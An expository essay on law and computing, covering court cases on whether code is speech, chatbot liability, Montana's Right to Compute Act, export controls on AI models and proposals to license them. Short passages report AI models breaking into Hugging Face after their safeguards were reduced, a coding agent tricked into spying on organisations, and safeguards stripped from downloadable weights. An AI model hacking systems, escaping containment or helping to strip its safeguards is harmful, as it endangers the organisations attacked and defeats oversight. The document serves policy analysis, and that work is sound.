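Bans on abuse images make a file illegal wherever it is. Under data protection law, a medical record can be lawful in a hospital but unlawful in an advertising agency, and it can become unlawful in the hospital once doctors no longer need it. The data controller has to keep justifying its use of the data, answer people who object, and report serious leaks. Regulators can choose a remedy to fit the breach, and ordering the destruction of a model is one of the most severe.

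This flexibility suits dual-use software better than a possession offence, since an honest user with good records can keep working. But it also makes the law expensive to follow and slow to enforce, as the OpenAI case showed.

Data protection law also doesn't cover many of the dangers that worry AI regulators. A model trained only on chemistry papers might help someone make a poison yet contain little personal data, so the GDPR would barely apply to it. Neither a deletion order nor an export licence can recall weights that have already been published.

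## Free speech limits on regulating code

Nobody can recall a published file, so a government that wants to keep a program or model out of circulation has to act before publication. In the United States, a rule that does this can be a prior restraint, an order or licensing system that stops speech in advance. Courts distrust prior restraints even more than punishment after the fact. But this distrust helps a programmer only if the First Amendment covers the code, and courts have disagreed about that since the 1990s.

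### The cryptography cases

The first cases challenged export licences for cryptography. In February 1994 Philip Karn asked the State Department whether he could export Bruce Schneier's book *Applied Cryptography*, which prints the source code of several ciphers. The Department said its rules did not apply to the book. A week later Karn asked about a diskette containing the same code, and the Department classified the diskette as a munition.

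Karn sued and lost. In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), Judge Charles Richey called Karn's constitutional claims "meritless" and thought the dispute belonged to Congress and the President. Richey assumed that the code was speech but held that the rule was content-neutral, because the government was worried about what foreigners could do with the diskette and not about any idea it expressed. The export rule passed the test from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), a form of intermediate scrutiny for rules that limit expression only incidentally. In *O'Brien*, the Supreme Court had upheld a conviction for burning a draft card. An appeals court sent Karn's case back in 1997 after the export rules changed, so Richey's decision has little legal force today.

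Daniel Bernstein got further with his lawsuit. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he had written an encryption program called Snuffle, partly to make a political point. The export rules controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions, whose output nobody can practically reverse. Bernstein thought this distinction was absurd, and Snuffle showed how to build a cipher around such a function. The source code filled fewer than four printed pages and left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything until somebody added one. The State Department told him he needed a licence to export the code, a set of instructions in English, and even his academic paper, though it reversed its decision on the paper after he sued.

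In May 1999, two of three Ninth Circuit judges ruled for Bernstein in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that code is different because it can control a computer directly. Fletcher answered that computers would soon respond to spoken commands too, and that this could not give officials the power to license speech.

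Once the judges had decided that the code was expressive, the licensing system was hard to defend. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export conflicted with national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide, unless they referred the application to the President, in which case there was no time limit. No court could review a refusal. Fletcher stressed that the holding was narrow, saying that much software is not expressive and giving no opinion on object code. Judge Thomas Nelson dissented, arguing that nearly everyone who wants encryption code wants to encrypt something, and that few people can read it.

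*Bernstein* binds no court, though people often cite it as the case that made code speech. In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit voted to rehear the case before a larger group of judges, and Chief Judge Hug withdrew the earlier opinion in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999). The rehearing never happened because the government relaxed its rules first. According to Bernstein's website, cr.yp.to, the government backed away from the remaining rules at a hearing in October 2002, and the trial judge later dismissed the case as unripe, meaning too early to decide. *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003), a blog post, accused the government of easing its rules whenever a court seemed about to strike them down.

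In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), which is still good law, the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website to show students how computers work. Officials told him he could export a printed chapter of his textbook without a licence, but would need one for an electronic version if it contained controlled software. Chief Judge Boyce Martin, who wrote the court's opinion, compared source code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate.

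Martin thought a court should first decide whether code is speech, and consider what the code does only when asking whether the government has a good enough reason to restrict it. For that second step he pointed to intermediate scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the harm is real and that the rule will reduce it. The judges did not apply this test or strike down the export rules. They returned the case to the trial judge, who first had to decide whether Junger could challenge the relaxed rules as a whole. *Junger* binds federal trial courts in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, but only on source code.

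### A program that unlocks films

Eric Corley, the publisher of a hackers' magazine, posted DeCSS, a program that decrypts DVDs, and linked to websites that offered it. Film studios sued him under section 1201, the ban on tools for breaking digital locks. In *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Eric Corley* (Newman, 2001), the Second Circuit accepted that source code and object code can be speech when one programmer shares them with another. But the ban applied to DeCSS because the program could make a computer unlock a disc, and the court held that this capability was not speech. It applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the order against posting the program or knowingly linking to it.

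*Corley* binds federal trial courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont. It is probably the most useful of these precedents for a government that wants to restrict a dangerous program, because under it the government can win even if the First Amendment covers the code.

The judges also relied on their decision from a year earlier about a program that told customers when to buy and sell currency futures. Its sellers had told customers to follow the signals automatically. The program therefore worked without engaging the customer's mind or will, and the First Amendment did not cover selling it for that use. This matters for AI because some people read a model's answer and think about it, while others connect the model to software that acts on the answer immediately.

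### *Defense Distributed* and the gun files

In 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas organisation, published files for the Liberator, a 3D-printable plastic pistol. The pistol has no serial number, so police cannot trace it. The State Department ordered the group to take the files down under the arms-export rules. Von Sohsten's *Is Code Protected Speech?* explains that the Fifth Circuit refused in 2016 to let the files go back online during the group's lawsuit, because publication would be permanent. The judges did not decide whether the files were speech. The government settled in 2018, and a State Department spokesman later confirmed that the Justice Department had expected to lose on the First Amendment.

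New Jersey's attorney general then threatened to sue in July 2018, and in November the state's legislature made it a crime to distribute certain digital instructions to anyone in the state who is not a registered or licensed gun manufacturer. The law covers design files and similar code that someone could use to 3D-print a gun or gun part. Sharing one file is a second-degree crime, which in New Jersey normally means five to ten years in prison. Defense Distributed still publishes its files but screens out people in New Jersey who lack a federal firearms licence.

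Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, challenged the law. After years of argument over whether the case belonged in Texas or New Jersey, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ruled against them on 12 February 2026. The three judges rejected a claim that the law was too vague. They also refused to consider whether it violated the right to bear arms, because nobody in the case had said the law stopped them from printing a gun.

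On free speech, the challengers argued that the First Amendment covers all computer code. Judge Cheryl Krause, writing for the court, held that it can cover code but does not cover "purely functional code with no expressive purpose, use, or intent". A person who wants protection has to show that the law burdens a use of code that communicates ideas. Courts should consider:

1. The technical nature of the code, such as whether it is source code or object code.
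2. How people use it in context.
3. Who is communicating through it, and with whom or what.
4. Whether its purpose is to perform a function, express an idea or both.
5. What it communicates, if anything.

Krause disputed *Junger*'s comparison of code to a musical score. Writing and playing music are always expressive, so a score has no purely functional use, but code can carry out an inexpressive task once somebody has written it. She borrowed an example from the law professor Orin Kerr, who observed that robbing a bank is an excellent way to teach someone how to rob one, yet nobody has a free speech right to do it. If all code were speech, laws against spreading ransomware would also be suspect.

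The challengers' fallback argument was that their files contained information. Krause compared the files to aeronautical charts, which also contain information but which courts have treated as products because pilots use them much as they use a compass.

Her reply shows that the comparison with scores cannot support covering *all* code, but *Junger* may still have reached the right result. Junger wrote his programs for students to read, so he would probably have satisfied the five factors. Under *Junger*, a professor who posts source code starts with First Amendment protection and the government must justify its rule, whereas under *Defense Distributed* the professor must first describe how people use the code and what it tells them.

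The challengers lost because they did not meet that burden. Their complaint listed file types and said that the files had technical, scientific, artistic and political value, but it did not explain which files the law covered or what they conveyed. The trial judge had offered them a chance to add details, and they had declined. The appeals judges therefore did not decide whether gun files are speech or whether the New Jersey law is a prior restraint. They also did not decide how courts should classify design files, which are neither quite source code nor object code, or what level of scrutiny would apply if the First Amendment covered the files.

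The Third Circuit denied a rehearing on 10 April 2026, and in August the challengers asked the Supreme Court to take the case. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Blackman and Flores (2026) argue that the decision conflicts openly with *Junger*. They reason that courts treat threats and incitement as speech before asking whether the government may punish them, so code's potential for harm should likewise matter only at the second step. They also object that judges now expect expert technical detail before the parties have gathered evidence. Two weeks after the ruling, a federal trial judge in Florida adopted the five factors and denied temporary relief to a challenger who had not supplied enough facts to apply them.

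The Supreme Court docket for *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026) shows some interest from the justices. New Jersey had waived its right to respond, but on 24 September the Court asked for a response, which it usually does only when at least one justice wants a closer look. New Jersey filed its brief on 25 November, and the docket listed no decision as of 2 December. Even if the justices take the case, they could limit it to the petition's first question, which concerns the dispute over Texas and New Jersey.

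The two approaches would often lead to the same result. A ransomware author who challenged a ban would lose under *Junger* too, because the ban would easily survive intermediate scrutiny. The approaches differ most for licensing systems, because the First Amendment requires clear standards and deadlines for officials, and access to the courts for applicants, only if it covers code.

### Four kinds of file under the five factors

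The Third Circuit did not apply its factors to any particular file. The table shows how they would probably apply to four common kinds.

| Factor | Published source code | Compiled malware | Model weights | A model's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical nature | Text that programmers can read | Instructions for a machine | Up to hundreds of billions of numbers | Mostly ordinary language and pictures |
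| Use | People read, change and run it | Attackers run it on a victim's computer | Most users run them, and a few researchers study them | People read them, or software acts on them |
| Who communicates with whom | Programmers with each other and with computers | An attacker with a computer | A developer mostly with computers | Unclear speaker, usually a human reader |
| Purpose | To explain a method and carry it out | To carry out an attack | To make a working model | To inform, entertain or complete a task |
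| What it communicates | How the program works | Almost nothing | Very little that a person can read | Often ideas and facts |
| Probable result | Covered | Not covered | Usually not covered | Disputed |

The strength of a free speech claim can depend on who shares the code and why. A security researcher who sends a malware sample to colleagues for analysis has a much stronger claim than the person who wrote it to extort hospitals. *Corley* would support the researcher's claim even though the sample is object code.

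Weights also vary in how much they tell a reader. Anyone can see from the two-word spam filter's weights that "free" counts for more than "winner", but nobody can read a large language model this way. Still, if a researcher discovers that changing a few of a model's weights removes its safeguards, and publishes the altered file so that others can check the result, that looks a lot like Bernstein publishing Snuffle. A company that posts the same file for customers to run has a weaker free speech claim.

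The five factors fit a model's outputs worst, because the judges who wrote them had code in mind. If a model writes a poem, the result is ordinary text, and the hard question is whose speech it is. If a model writes a program, a court can apply the five factors to it as it would to any other program. If an AI agent sends a bank's computer a command to transfer money, no human reads the command, and *Corley* suggests that it is not speech.

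### The argument over model weights

Rozenshtein, who criticised the June 2026 order against Anthropic, argued in the legal publication Lawfare in 2024 that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute model weights. His main premise is that people load weights into a computer and run them, rather than using them to communicate with each other as programmers do with source code.

This is right about most downloads. The researcher with the altered weights is an exception, but a court could protect that researcher's publication without creating a general right and still uphold the rule for everyone else.

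A better objection is that people use models to produce speech, and the First Amendment can protect the tools of speech even if the tools are not themselves speech. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on paper and ink that fell almost entirely on a few large newspapers. A law that banned only models with a particular political slant would be open to a similar challenge. A law against publishing the weights of models that are unusually good at breaking into computers would be easier to defend, since its purpose is unrelated to what users want to write. It would still burden people who want to use the model to write novels, and a court might require the government to show that a narrower rule would not work as well.

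### Whose speech is a chatbot's answer?

The law professor Peter Salib argued in a 2024 article that AI outputs are not protected speech, because nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating. In his view, the AI system has no such rights, the developer did not choose the answer and may disagree with it, and the answer to a user's question is not the user's speech. Salib compares the developer to a parent, whose child's speech is not the parent's own. He still thinks outputs deserve some lesser protection, partly because people have an interest in receiving them.

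The premise about developers is strong when a chatbot answers an unusual question, but weaker when a developer has deliberately shaped the answer. Suppose a campaign group trains a chatbot to argue against a new motorway. The group may not know the chatbot's exact words in advance, but it knows the message, and a state that punished the group for that message would be punishing its opinion. Justice Amy Coney Barrett considered a similar distinction in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media. She thought an algorithm might just carry out its designers' expressive choices, but was less sure about an AI tool that is left to determine what counts as hateful.

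The premise about users also has limits. If a novelist asks a model for a chapter, edits it and publishes it, the published chapter is the novelist's speech, regardless of how a court would classify the model's draft.

Readers' rights are the bigger difficulty for Salib's argument. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The justices relied on the recipients' rights and did not ask whether the foreign governments that sent the mail had any. Readers may therefore have a right to receive material even if the speaker has no right to free speech. However, a person wrote that propaganda to persuade its readers, so the case does not settle whether readers have the same right when no person wrote the material for that purpose.

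Other lawyers, including some writing in Lawfare, have argued that AI rules should face strict scrutiny. The best argument for this is that many safety rules depend on content. A law requiring chatbots to refuse questions about nerve agents singles out a subject, and an official has to read the answer to know whether the company has broken the law. A state could not easily ban a chemistry textbook containing the same facts.

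This argument works only if the First Amendment covers the outputs, and only against some laws. A duty to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations does not depend on the content of their outputs, although forcing a developer to publish statements about its models raises separate questions about compelled speech. A law aimed at unprotected speech may get only intermediate scrutiny after *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*. Laws can also survive strict scrutiny. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving terrorist groups expert advice, even though it applied a demanding test because the ban depended on what the adviser said. A narrow rule about working instructions for a nerve agent might survive for similar reasons, but a broad rule against "dangerous" answers almost certainly would not.

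TechFreedom, a policy group generally sceptical of technology regulation, argued in a 2026 paper that the First Amendment protects AI. This position does not require giving rights to machines, because developers and users have rights of their own. Precedent also supports it. The Supreme Court extended protection to films in 1952, the internet in 1997 and video games in 2011, each time over objections that the new medium was different.

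But a human wrote the dialogue in those films and games. The premise that AI is just another medium assumes that someone is using it to say something, which Salib disputes. The premise is most convincing when a person uses a model as a writing tool and least so when an agent operates other software. Even where it holds, First Amendment coverage does not make a company immune from regulation, since newspapers have full First Amendment rights and still have to obey employment and tax law.

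### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

A federal judge in Florida considered some of these arguments in Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character Technologies, its founders and Google. Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, the company's service for talking to invented characters. Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment barred her claims because its users have a right to receive the chatbots' words.

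In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the case. She accepted that the company could assert its users' free speech rights, but she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbots' output was speech. In her view, the company had compared chatbots to films and video games without explaining why words strung together by a language model are expressive. She also let product liability claims proceed where they concerned the app's design, such as its lack of age checks, rather than the ideas in the conversations.

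The ruling is narrower than many accounts suggest. Conway did not hold that AI outputs are not speech, and the company could have raised the issue again with more evidence. A trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts, and no appeals court will review this one because the parties told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle.

Her distinction between design and ideas may outlast her doubts about speech. The Ninth Circuit drew a similar distinction in 1991, in the case from which the Third Circuit took its comparison with aeronautical charts. Two people had picked and eaten poisonous mushrooms after relying on an encyclopedia, and both needed liver transplants. The court held that the publisher was not liable under product liability law, because a book's ideas are not a product, and distinguished earlier cases about faulty charts. A chatbot's long answer about mushrooms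 is much like the book, while a missing age check is easier to treat as a defect. A chatbot that encourages a lonely teenager to keep talking will be harder to classify, since it does so through words.

### Montana's right to compute

A legislature can protect computing by statute where the Constitution does not. Montana did so in April 2025 with the Right to Compute Act, the first state law of its kind. When a Montanan challenges a limit on owning or using computational resources, the government must justify the limit under the Act's version of strict scrutiny. The challenger does not have to prove that code or model weights are speech.

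The Act applies only to limits on using those resources "for lawful purposes", which already exempts most existing criminal laws. A man who stores abuse images or breaks into his neighbour's computer has no lawful purpose, so the state does not have to defend the laws against these acts under the strict test. But the phrase cannot exempt every new ban, or the Act would protect nothing. If Billings made it illegal to run a large AI model at home, the city might argue that the Act did not apply because running one was no longer lawful. A court would have to ask whether the resident's purpose was lawful apart from the new rule.

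Rules about equipment are harder to classify than crimes. A company running an ordinary data centre has a lawful purpose even if its fans break a local noise limit, so the strict test could apply to an old rule written without computers in mind. Legislators anticipated some of these conflicts and listed controlling data-centre nuisances as a compelling interest. The list also includes stopping fraud and protecting people, especially minors, from those who knowingly distribute harmful deepfakes. The city or county would still have to show that its noise rule was narrow enough.

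The Act is designed to discourage restrictions on computing, but it also regulates a dangerous use. A company that lets an AI system control critical infrastructure, such as part of the power grid, must write a risk management policy.

The Act's main weakness is that it is an ordinary statute. Montana's legislators can repeal it or exempt a later law that restricts a particular kind of AI. The Act constrains cities, counties and state agencies more, because they cannot change it. A constitutional amendment would bind the legislature too, but would need the voters' approval.

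The American Legislative Exchange Council, an organisation of mostly conservative state legislators, has published a model bill based on Montana's. Ohio legislators introduced a version in 2025, and New Hampshire's 2026 bill failed.

State laws of this kind can't limit the federal government, because the US Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law. An online service in Montana still has to report the abuse images it knows about, and a Montanan who breaks into a computer can't cite the right to compute as a defense to a CFAA charge.

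## Arguments over whether these precedents fit AI

People on both sides of the debate over AI regulation cite older limits on computing. Some think the failure of encryption controls shows that governments can't restrict AI, while others could point to the ban on abuse images as proof that strict limits on private computers are acceptable. Each argument works only if AI shares the features that made encryption controls fail or made the ban acceptable.

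### "Encryption controls failed, so AI controls will fail"

This argument has three premises: software costs almost nothing to copy, foreigners will supply whatever American companies are barred from selling, and nobody can take back a file after publishing it. All three were largely true of PGP and are true of many AI models whose weights anyone can download.

In their August 2026 paper, Woodward and Rogoyski accept that the argument has force. They reply that even if a restriction eventually fails, "it fails slowly", and a country without the best models for months or years suffers in the meantime. This fits the history of encryption controls, which probably delayed strong products by several years. Even a one-year delay could help a lot if defenders used it to fix the flaws that a new model can find.

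There is also a physical difference. An ordinary home computer could run PGP, but the largest AI models need far more hardware. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026 as a downloadable model, has 2.8 trillion weights. Even if each weight takes up only half a byte, the file is

2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1,400 gigabytes

which would fill the memory of 18 Nvidia H100s. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips. Most people who want to use a model this large will therefore rent access from a company, which can check who they are, keep records and limit their requests. Woodward and Rogoyski add that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for the most advanced models. Leading American developers also keep their best weights on servers they control, which is why Anthropic could withdraw two models from every user in June 2026.

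Keeping a model on a server achieves little if people can download another one that is nearly as good. In July, a British and American government evaluation measured how far Kimi K3, which can be downloaded, was behind the best closed models. On 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in a web browser's software, the best closed models reached the most serious outcome, running an attacker's own code, on about 20. Kimi K3 never did. In a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps of an attack once in ten attempts, and the best closed models did so six or seven times. The evaluators had switched off some of the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not have got the same results.

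Distillation can narrow the gap further, but companies can make it harder to do. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reports that Anthropic has restricted customers from editing earlier parts of a conversation, which could help them extract a model's reasoning. Such restrictions probably slow imitators more than they stop them, since a competitor can still learn from ordinary answers.

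### Chinese models in American companies

The best recent evidence on foreign supply comes from a joint report that the Republican chairmen of two US House committees published on 20 November 2026. They investigated where Chinese open-weight models come from, how their developers train them, and whether American companies have a good alternative, according to the House Select Committee on China's press release *Joint Investigation Report* (2026).

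The companies' answers show how common these models have become. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on US servers to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash, the food delivery company, has approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer, so spending figures are a poor measure of how many businesses use the models.

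In the foreword (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), the chairmen compare this to the spread of network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee warned about the equipment in 2012, but small rural phone companies kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen think models will be harder to remove, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing where it came from.

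The chairmen also argue that Chinese models are no longer "safely six months behind" American ones in fields such as cybersecurity. Their main example is a model from Zhipu, also known as Z.ai. In September an American developer reported that Zhipu's model could build complete exploits without human help about as well as Mythos Preview, a model judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. This example does little to support their argument, because five months is close to six. They are more convincing when they say that people can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing power. Five months also gives defenders little time to fix every flaw that such a model can find.

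The investigation focused on three companies, so it can't show how common Chinese models are nationwide. These companies also chose Chinese models because they were cheap, easy to adapt and good enough, not because an export rule had cut them off from American ones. The case shows that substitutes exist, but not how many foreign customers would switch to them because of a new American export control.

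The foreign supply of models could also shrink. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that President Xi Jinping called for both openness and "security and controllability" in a July speech, and argues that Beijing has not decided how to balance them. Li (2026), in *US-China AI rivalry, part 2*, reports that Beijing was considering controls of its own on model weights and training data. Such controls could keep later models from leaving China, but would not recall the ones people already have.

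The US government can still restrict how people in the United States use a foreign model. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the chairmen made 12 recommendations, including barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They also want companies to list the AI components in their products and the country to develop its own open-weight models. A procurement ban is much easier to enforce than a ban on downloading, because a contractor that lies about its software can lose its contract. Even a narrow ban would need a transition period, since DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months.

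### What other technologies suggest

Satellite navigation, another possible comparison, suggests a different risk than encryption does. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the United States could deny other countries its GPS signal in a crisis. Europe built Galileo, Russia revived GLONASS and China built BeiDou, together spending tens of billions of dollars, partly to avoid depending on American promises. Controls on AI may therefore work at first but still encourage other countries to build or collect alternatives.

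Woodward and Rogoyski base this view on a review of published evidence, organised around the June 2026 shutdown. They conclude that most countries can't realistically train models as good as the leading ones, and should instead store downloadable weights, keep enough chips to run them, and negotiate guarantees of access. They also argue that governments that control the best models should publish their criteria for cutting people off. Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge that the paper generalises from a single shutdown and that much of its evidence on AI hacking comes from one company's account of how attackers misused its own model.

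Vermeer's RAND study of four earlier technologies gives a reason not to rely on any one precedent. It led him to three scenarios for AI:

- AI is very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on physical assets that governments can watch. Something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, might then suit it.
- AI poses little risk. Private bodies could then set most of the standards, as they do for the internet.
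- AI is dangerous but easy to build. Vermeer warns that aggressive controls might fail here, as they did with encryption, and looks to genetic engineering instead. In the 1970s, scientists paused some experiments until they had agreed on safety rules at a conference in Asilomar, California.

The third scenario is the hardest, and the Asilomar example is only limited reassurance. Asilomar worked among a fairly small group of researchers who agreed on the risks. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of gene-edited babies despite his country's rules and widespread warnings. A 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI models had almost no effect, and Vermeer notes that many of its own signatories ignored it.

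AI in 2026 fits two of the scenarios. Training a leading model takes a huge number of chips, but running a dangerous model that another developer has published takes far fewer. A government could reasonably use inspections for training and different measures for running published models.

Vermeer compares four cases qualitatively, and he chose them mainly because influential people were already citing them as models for AI. The comparison can suggest what to look for but can't measure how much any feature contributed to success. He quotes the scholar Matthijs Maas's warning that "half the lessons from history are wrong, but we don't know which half". Vermeer also wrote before AI models had broken into real companies by themselves, so his remark that catastrophic scenarios for AI lacked detail now applies less to hacking.

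### Abuse images as a precedent for banning models

A supporter of strict AI laws could point out that the law already sends people to prison for keeping abuse images on their own computers, and that hardly anyone objects. The supporter could then argue that if society accepts this limit, it should also accept one on models that could help someone attack a hospital or make a biological weapon.

Existing limits on computing defeat the claim that private computing is off limits to the law, but they don't justify banning any particular model. Abuse images have almost no lawful use, and making them harms a child, whereas the models that could help an attacker also do ordinary work such as summarising Airbnb's support calls. In July 2026 Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and other companies argued in a joint statement that defenders need models comparable to the attackers' to detect and simulate attacks.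 These companies have an interest in the matter because they sell or use open models, but network defenders do rely on attack tools.

Despite this objection, the argument still holds for a model built for one criminal purpose, because such a model may have as little lawful use as the images. Britain's offence of possessing an abuse-image generator is based on this idea. But it is hard to decide when a developer's choices have turned a general tool into a specialised one.

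Export law has faced a similar problem for decades. Kolja Brockmann examined it in a 2026 analysis for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) by applying the wording of international control lists to the parts of an AI system. Controls can cover software "specially designed or modified" for a controlled item, and technical information "required" for the item to reach its controlled performance.

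Suppose engineers are building a guided missile. The basic algorithm that learns to recognise objects will usually fail the "required" test, because photo apps use it too. A set of infrared tank pictures, labelled to match what the missile's camera sees, is much closer to passing. As developers collect, label and adapt data for a task, the purpose becomes easier to see. Brockmann thinks this helps regulators, because many arms manufacturers commission their own training data.

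The approach works less well for general models that someone later puts into a weapon. SIPRI warns that controlling every transfer of such models would seriously disrupt AI development and trade. Material in the public domain is generally exempt, and authorities may need digital forensics to discover that someone has sent a file abroad. SIPRI recommends clearer guidance on which uses trigger controls, and adding sensitive technologies such as face recognition to the control lists. Its analysis interprets legal definitions and does not test how well licensing has worked, so it is better evidence of what the rules cover than of whether they prevent misuse.

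### Punishing acts instead of tools

A third argument is based on the CFAA, which punishes people who break into computers but leaves honest programmers alone, even if their programs could help an intruder. Legislators could treat AI the same way and act only after someone misuses it. The argument assumes that investigators can find a guilty person, that the threat of punishment will discourage others, and that society can recover from the harm.

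AI weakens all three assumptions. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had tricked its coding agent into spying on about thirty organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the agent did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. There were many human culprits, but an American prosecutor can rarely arrest people who work for a foreign state. Attacks may also become too cheap for occasional prosecutions to deter. In early 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that a full attempt at a simulated attack on a company cost about £65, although no public model it tested completed the attack.

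Punishment may come too late for very large harms. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, observe that governments have usually adapted to technology after disasters. The US created its federal aviation regulator after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. Society could learn from that collision and make later flights safer, but Mark and Scher doubt that it would get a second chance with an AI system that surpassed human intelligence and pursued the wrong goals. The weight of this argument depends on how likely such a system is, which their paper does not estimate because it is about law. Smaller disasters can also be irreversible, since imprisoning someone for engineering an epidemic would not bring back the people it killed.

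The problem of having no one to hold responsible is easier to solve. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, many journalists wrote that the models had "gone rogue". Woodward and Rogoyski object that this wording shifts attention from the people at OpenAI who had reduced the models' safeguards and failed to isolate the test. On this view, those people can be held responsible, and making reckless containment a crime could cover them without banning models that can hack. Such a law would still depend on people taking precautions in advance, since no penalty could undo a disaster.

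### Numerical limits or broad standards

Critics of broad laws point to the CFAA's undefined phrase "without authorization", which prosecutors once stretched to cover a false social media profile. They conclude AI rules should be narrow from the start. Dave Aitel, the founder of a computer security company, made a related case for numerical limits in *We Need a Drastic Rethink on Export Controls for AI*. He criticised a January 2020 American export rule on software that trains a neural network to find objects in aerial and satellite images.

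The rule described four features, including a graphical interface and a step that adjusts the scale, colour and rotation of sample pictures. According to Aitel, only the fourth, which matches rotation patterns in such images, set the software apart from ordinary machine learning. The same code could also fall outside the rule if someone used it on medical scans. He preferred limits like those for chips, where a manufacturer can export a chip with 15-nanometre features but not one with 7-nanometre features. He added that the more generally useful a technology is, the less a control on one use can achieve.

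A numerical threshold shows companies whether a rule applies to them and gives officials less room to favour anyone. But there is no known numerical measure of how dangerous a program is. The usual substitute is the amount of computation used in training, although thresholds based on it go out of date quickly and miss small models that learn from large ones. A broad standard avoids these problems. Congress restricted computer access "without authorization" before the web existed, and courts can still apply the phrase to AI agents. But that breadth also lets prosecutors and agencies extend a standard to conduct that legislators never considered, and it can lead to inconsistent results. Brockmann found that some countries apply the test of special design more strictly than others.

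Numerical thresholds and general standards work better together. A threshold can determine which developers have obligations, since they need to know this in advance, and a standard such as "reasonable precautions" can define those obligations. In a July 2026 letter to the US government, the Little Tech Association, writing for 179 founders and companies, proposed a different trigger. Safeguards would depend on a model's capabilities, its users and how they deploy it, not on whether its developer had published the weights. Capabilities are closer than computing power to what regulators worry about, but tests may miss capabilities that users later discover.

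### Licensing models like aircraft, medicines or reactors

Some proposals would require a developer to get permission before training or releasing a powerful model. Mark and Scher describe three American agencies that could serve as templates. The Federal Aviation Administration approves an aircraft's design and then, separately, its manufacture. The Food and Drug Administration supervises a medicine from laboratory research through human trials to monitoring after sale. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires permission both to build a reactor and to operate it. An AI regulator could similarly require a developer to show that a model is safe before training it, publishing its weights or letting customers use it online.

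The drug and aviation industries show that licensing need not end innovation, but their comparison with AI is loose. A drug trial tests a medicine for a particular disease, while people use one AI model for thousands of tasks. Aviation regulators can ground a faulty aircraft, but no regulator can recall a downloaded model, so permission to publish weights would need the strictest test. An American licensing requirement would not stop Chinese companies such as Zhipu and Moonshot from publishing their models' weights.

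The main constitutional objection is that a licensing system is a prior restraint if the First Amendment covers what it restricts. Mark and Scher think courts would probably protect training algorithms, which researchers write and discuss, but not weights. On weights, they claim that the Ninth Circuit refused to protect object code in *Bernstein*, but the judges gave no opinion on object code. The Third Circuit's 2026 ruling on gun files offers better support for their view, because its test is whether a use of code communicates ideas.

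If the First Amendment did cover the release of a model, Mark and Scher argue that a licensing system could survive with four safeguards: clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. The old encryption licences lacked most of these. A system that ignored the content of speech might not need them, but it is hard to argue that safety tests ignore content when they judge a model's answers by it. A court might therefore apply strict scrutiny. Mark and Scher think a narrow rule could still pass, as the ban on expert advice to terrorist groups did.

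Critics rightly reply that training a model to avoid one kind of answer can change others in ways its developer did not intend. Researchers have found, for example, that training a model to write insecure code can make it give malicious answers in unrelated conversations. If a mandatory safety test led developers to change a model's political answers too, the government would struggle to show that it had restricted no more speech than necessary. Mark and Scher expect better methods to reduce these side effects, but a court would judge the methods available at the time.

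Licensing research papers would be much harder to defend. The Atomic Energy Act makes some nuclear research secret from the moment anyone produces it, and in 1979 a federal judge blocked the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. To justify a restraint like this, the government has to show that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. Mark and Scher concede that no clear precedent extends this reasoning to speculative risks from AI.

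Even a constitutional licensing system would need a new statute, because Congress has not given any agency general authority to license AI models. The statute should state when a developer becomes legally entitled to release a model, since an agency could refuse permission after the developer has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on training. Mark and Scher consider slow agency rulemaking the largest obstacle. Rules that take years to write could be out of date before the first developer applies for a license.
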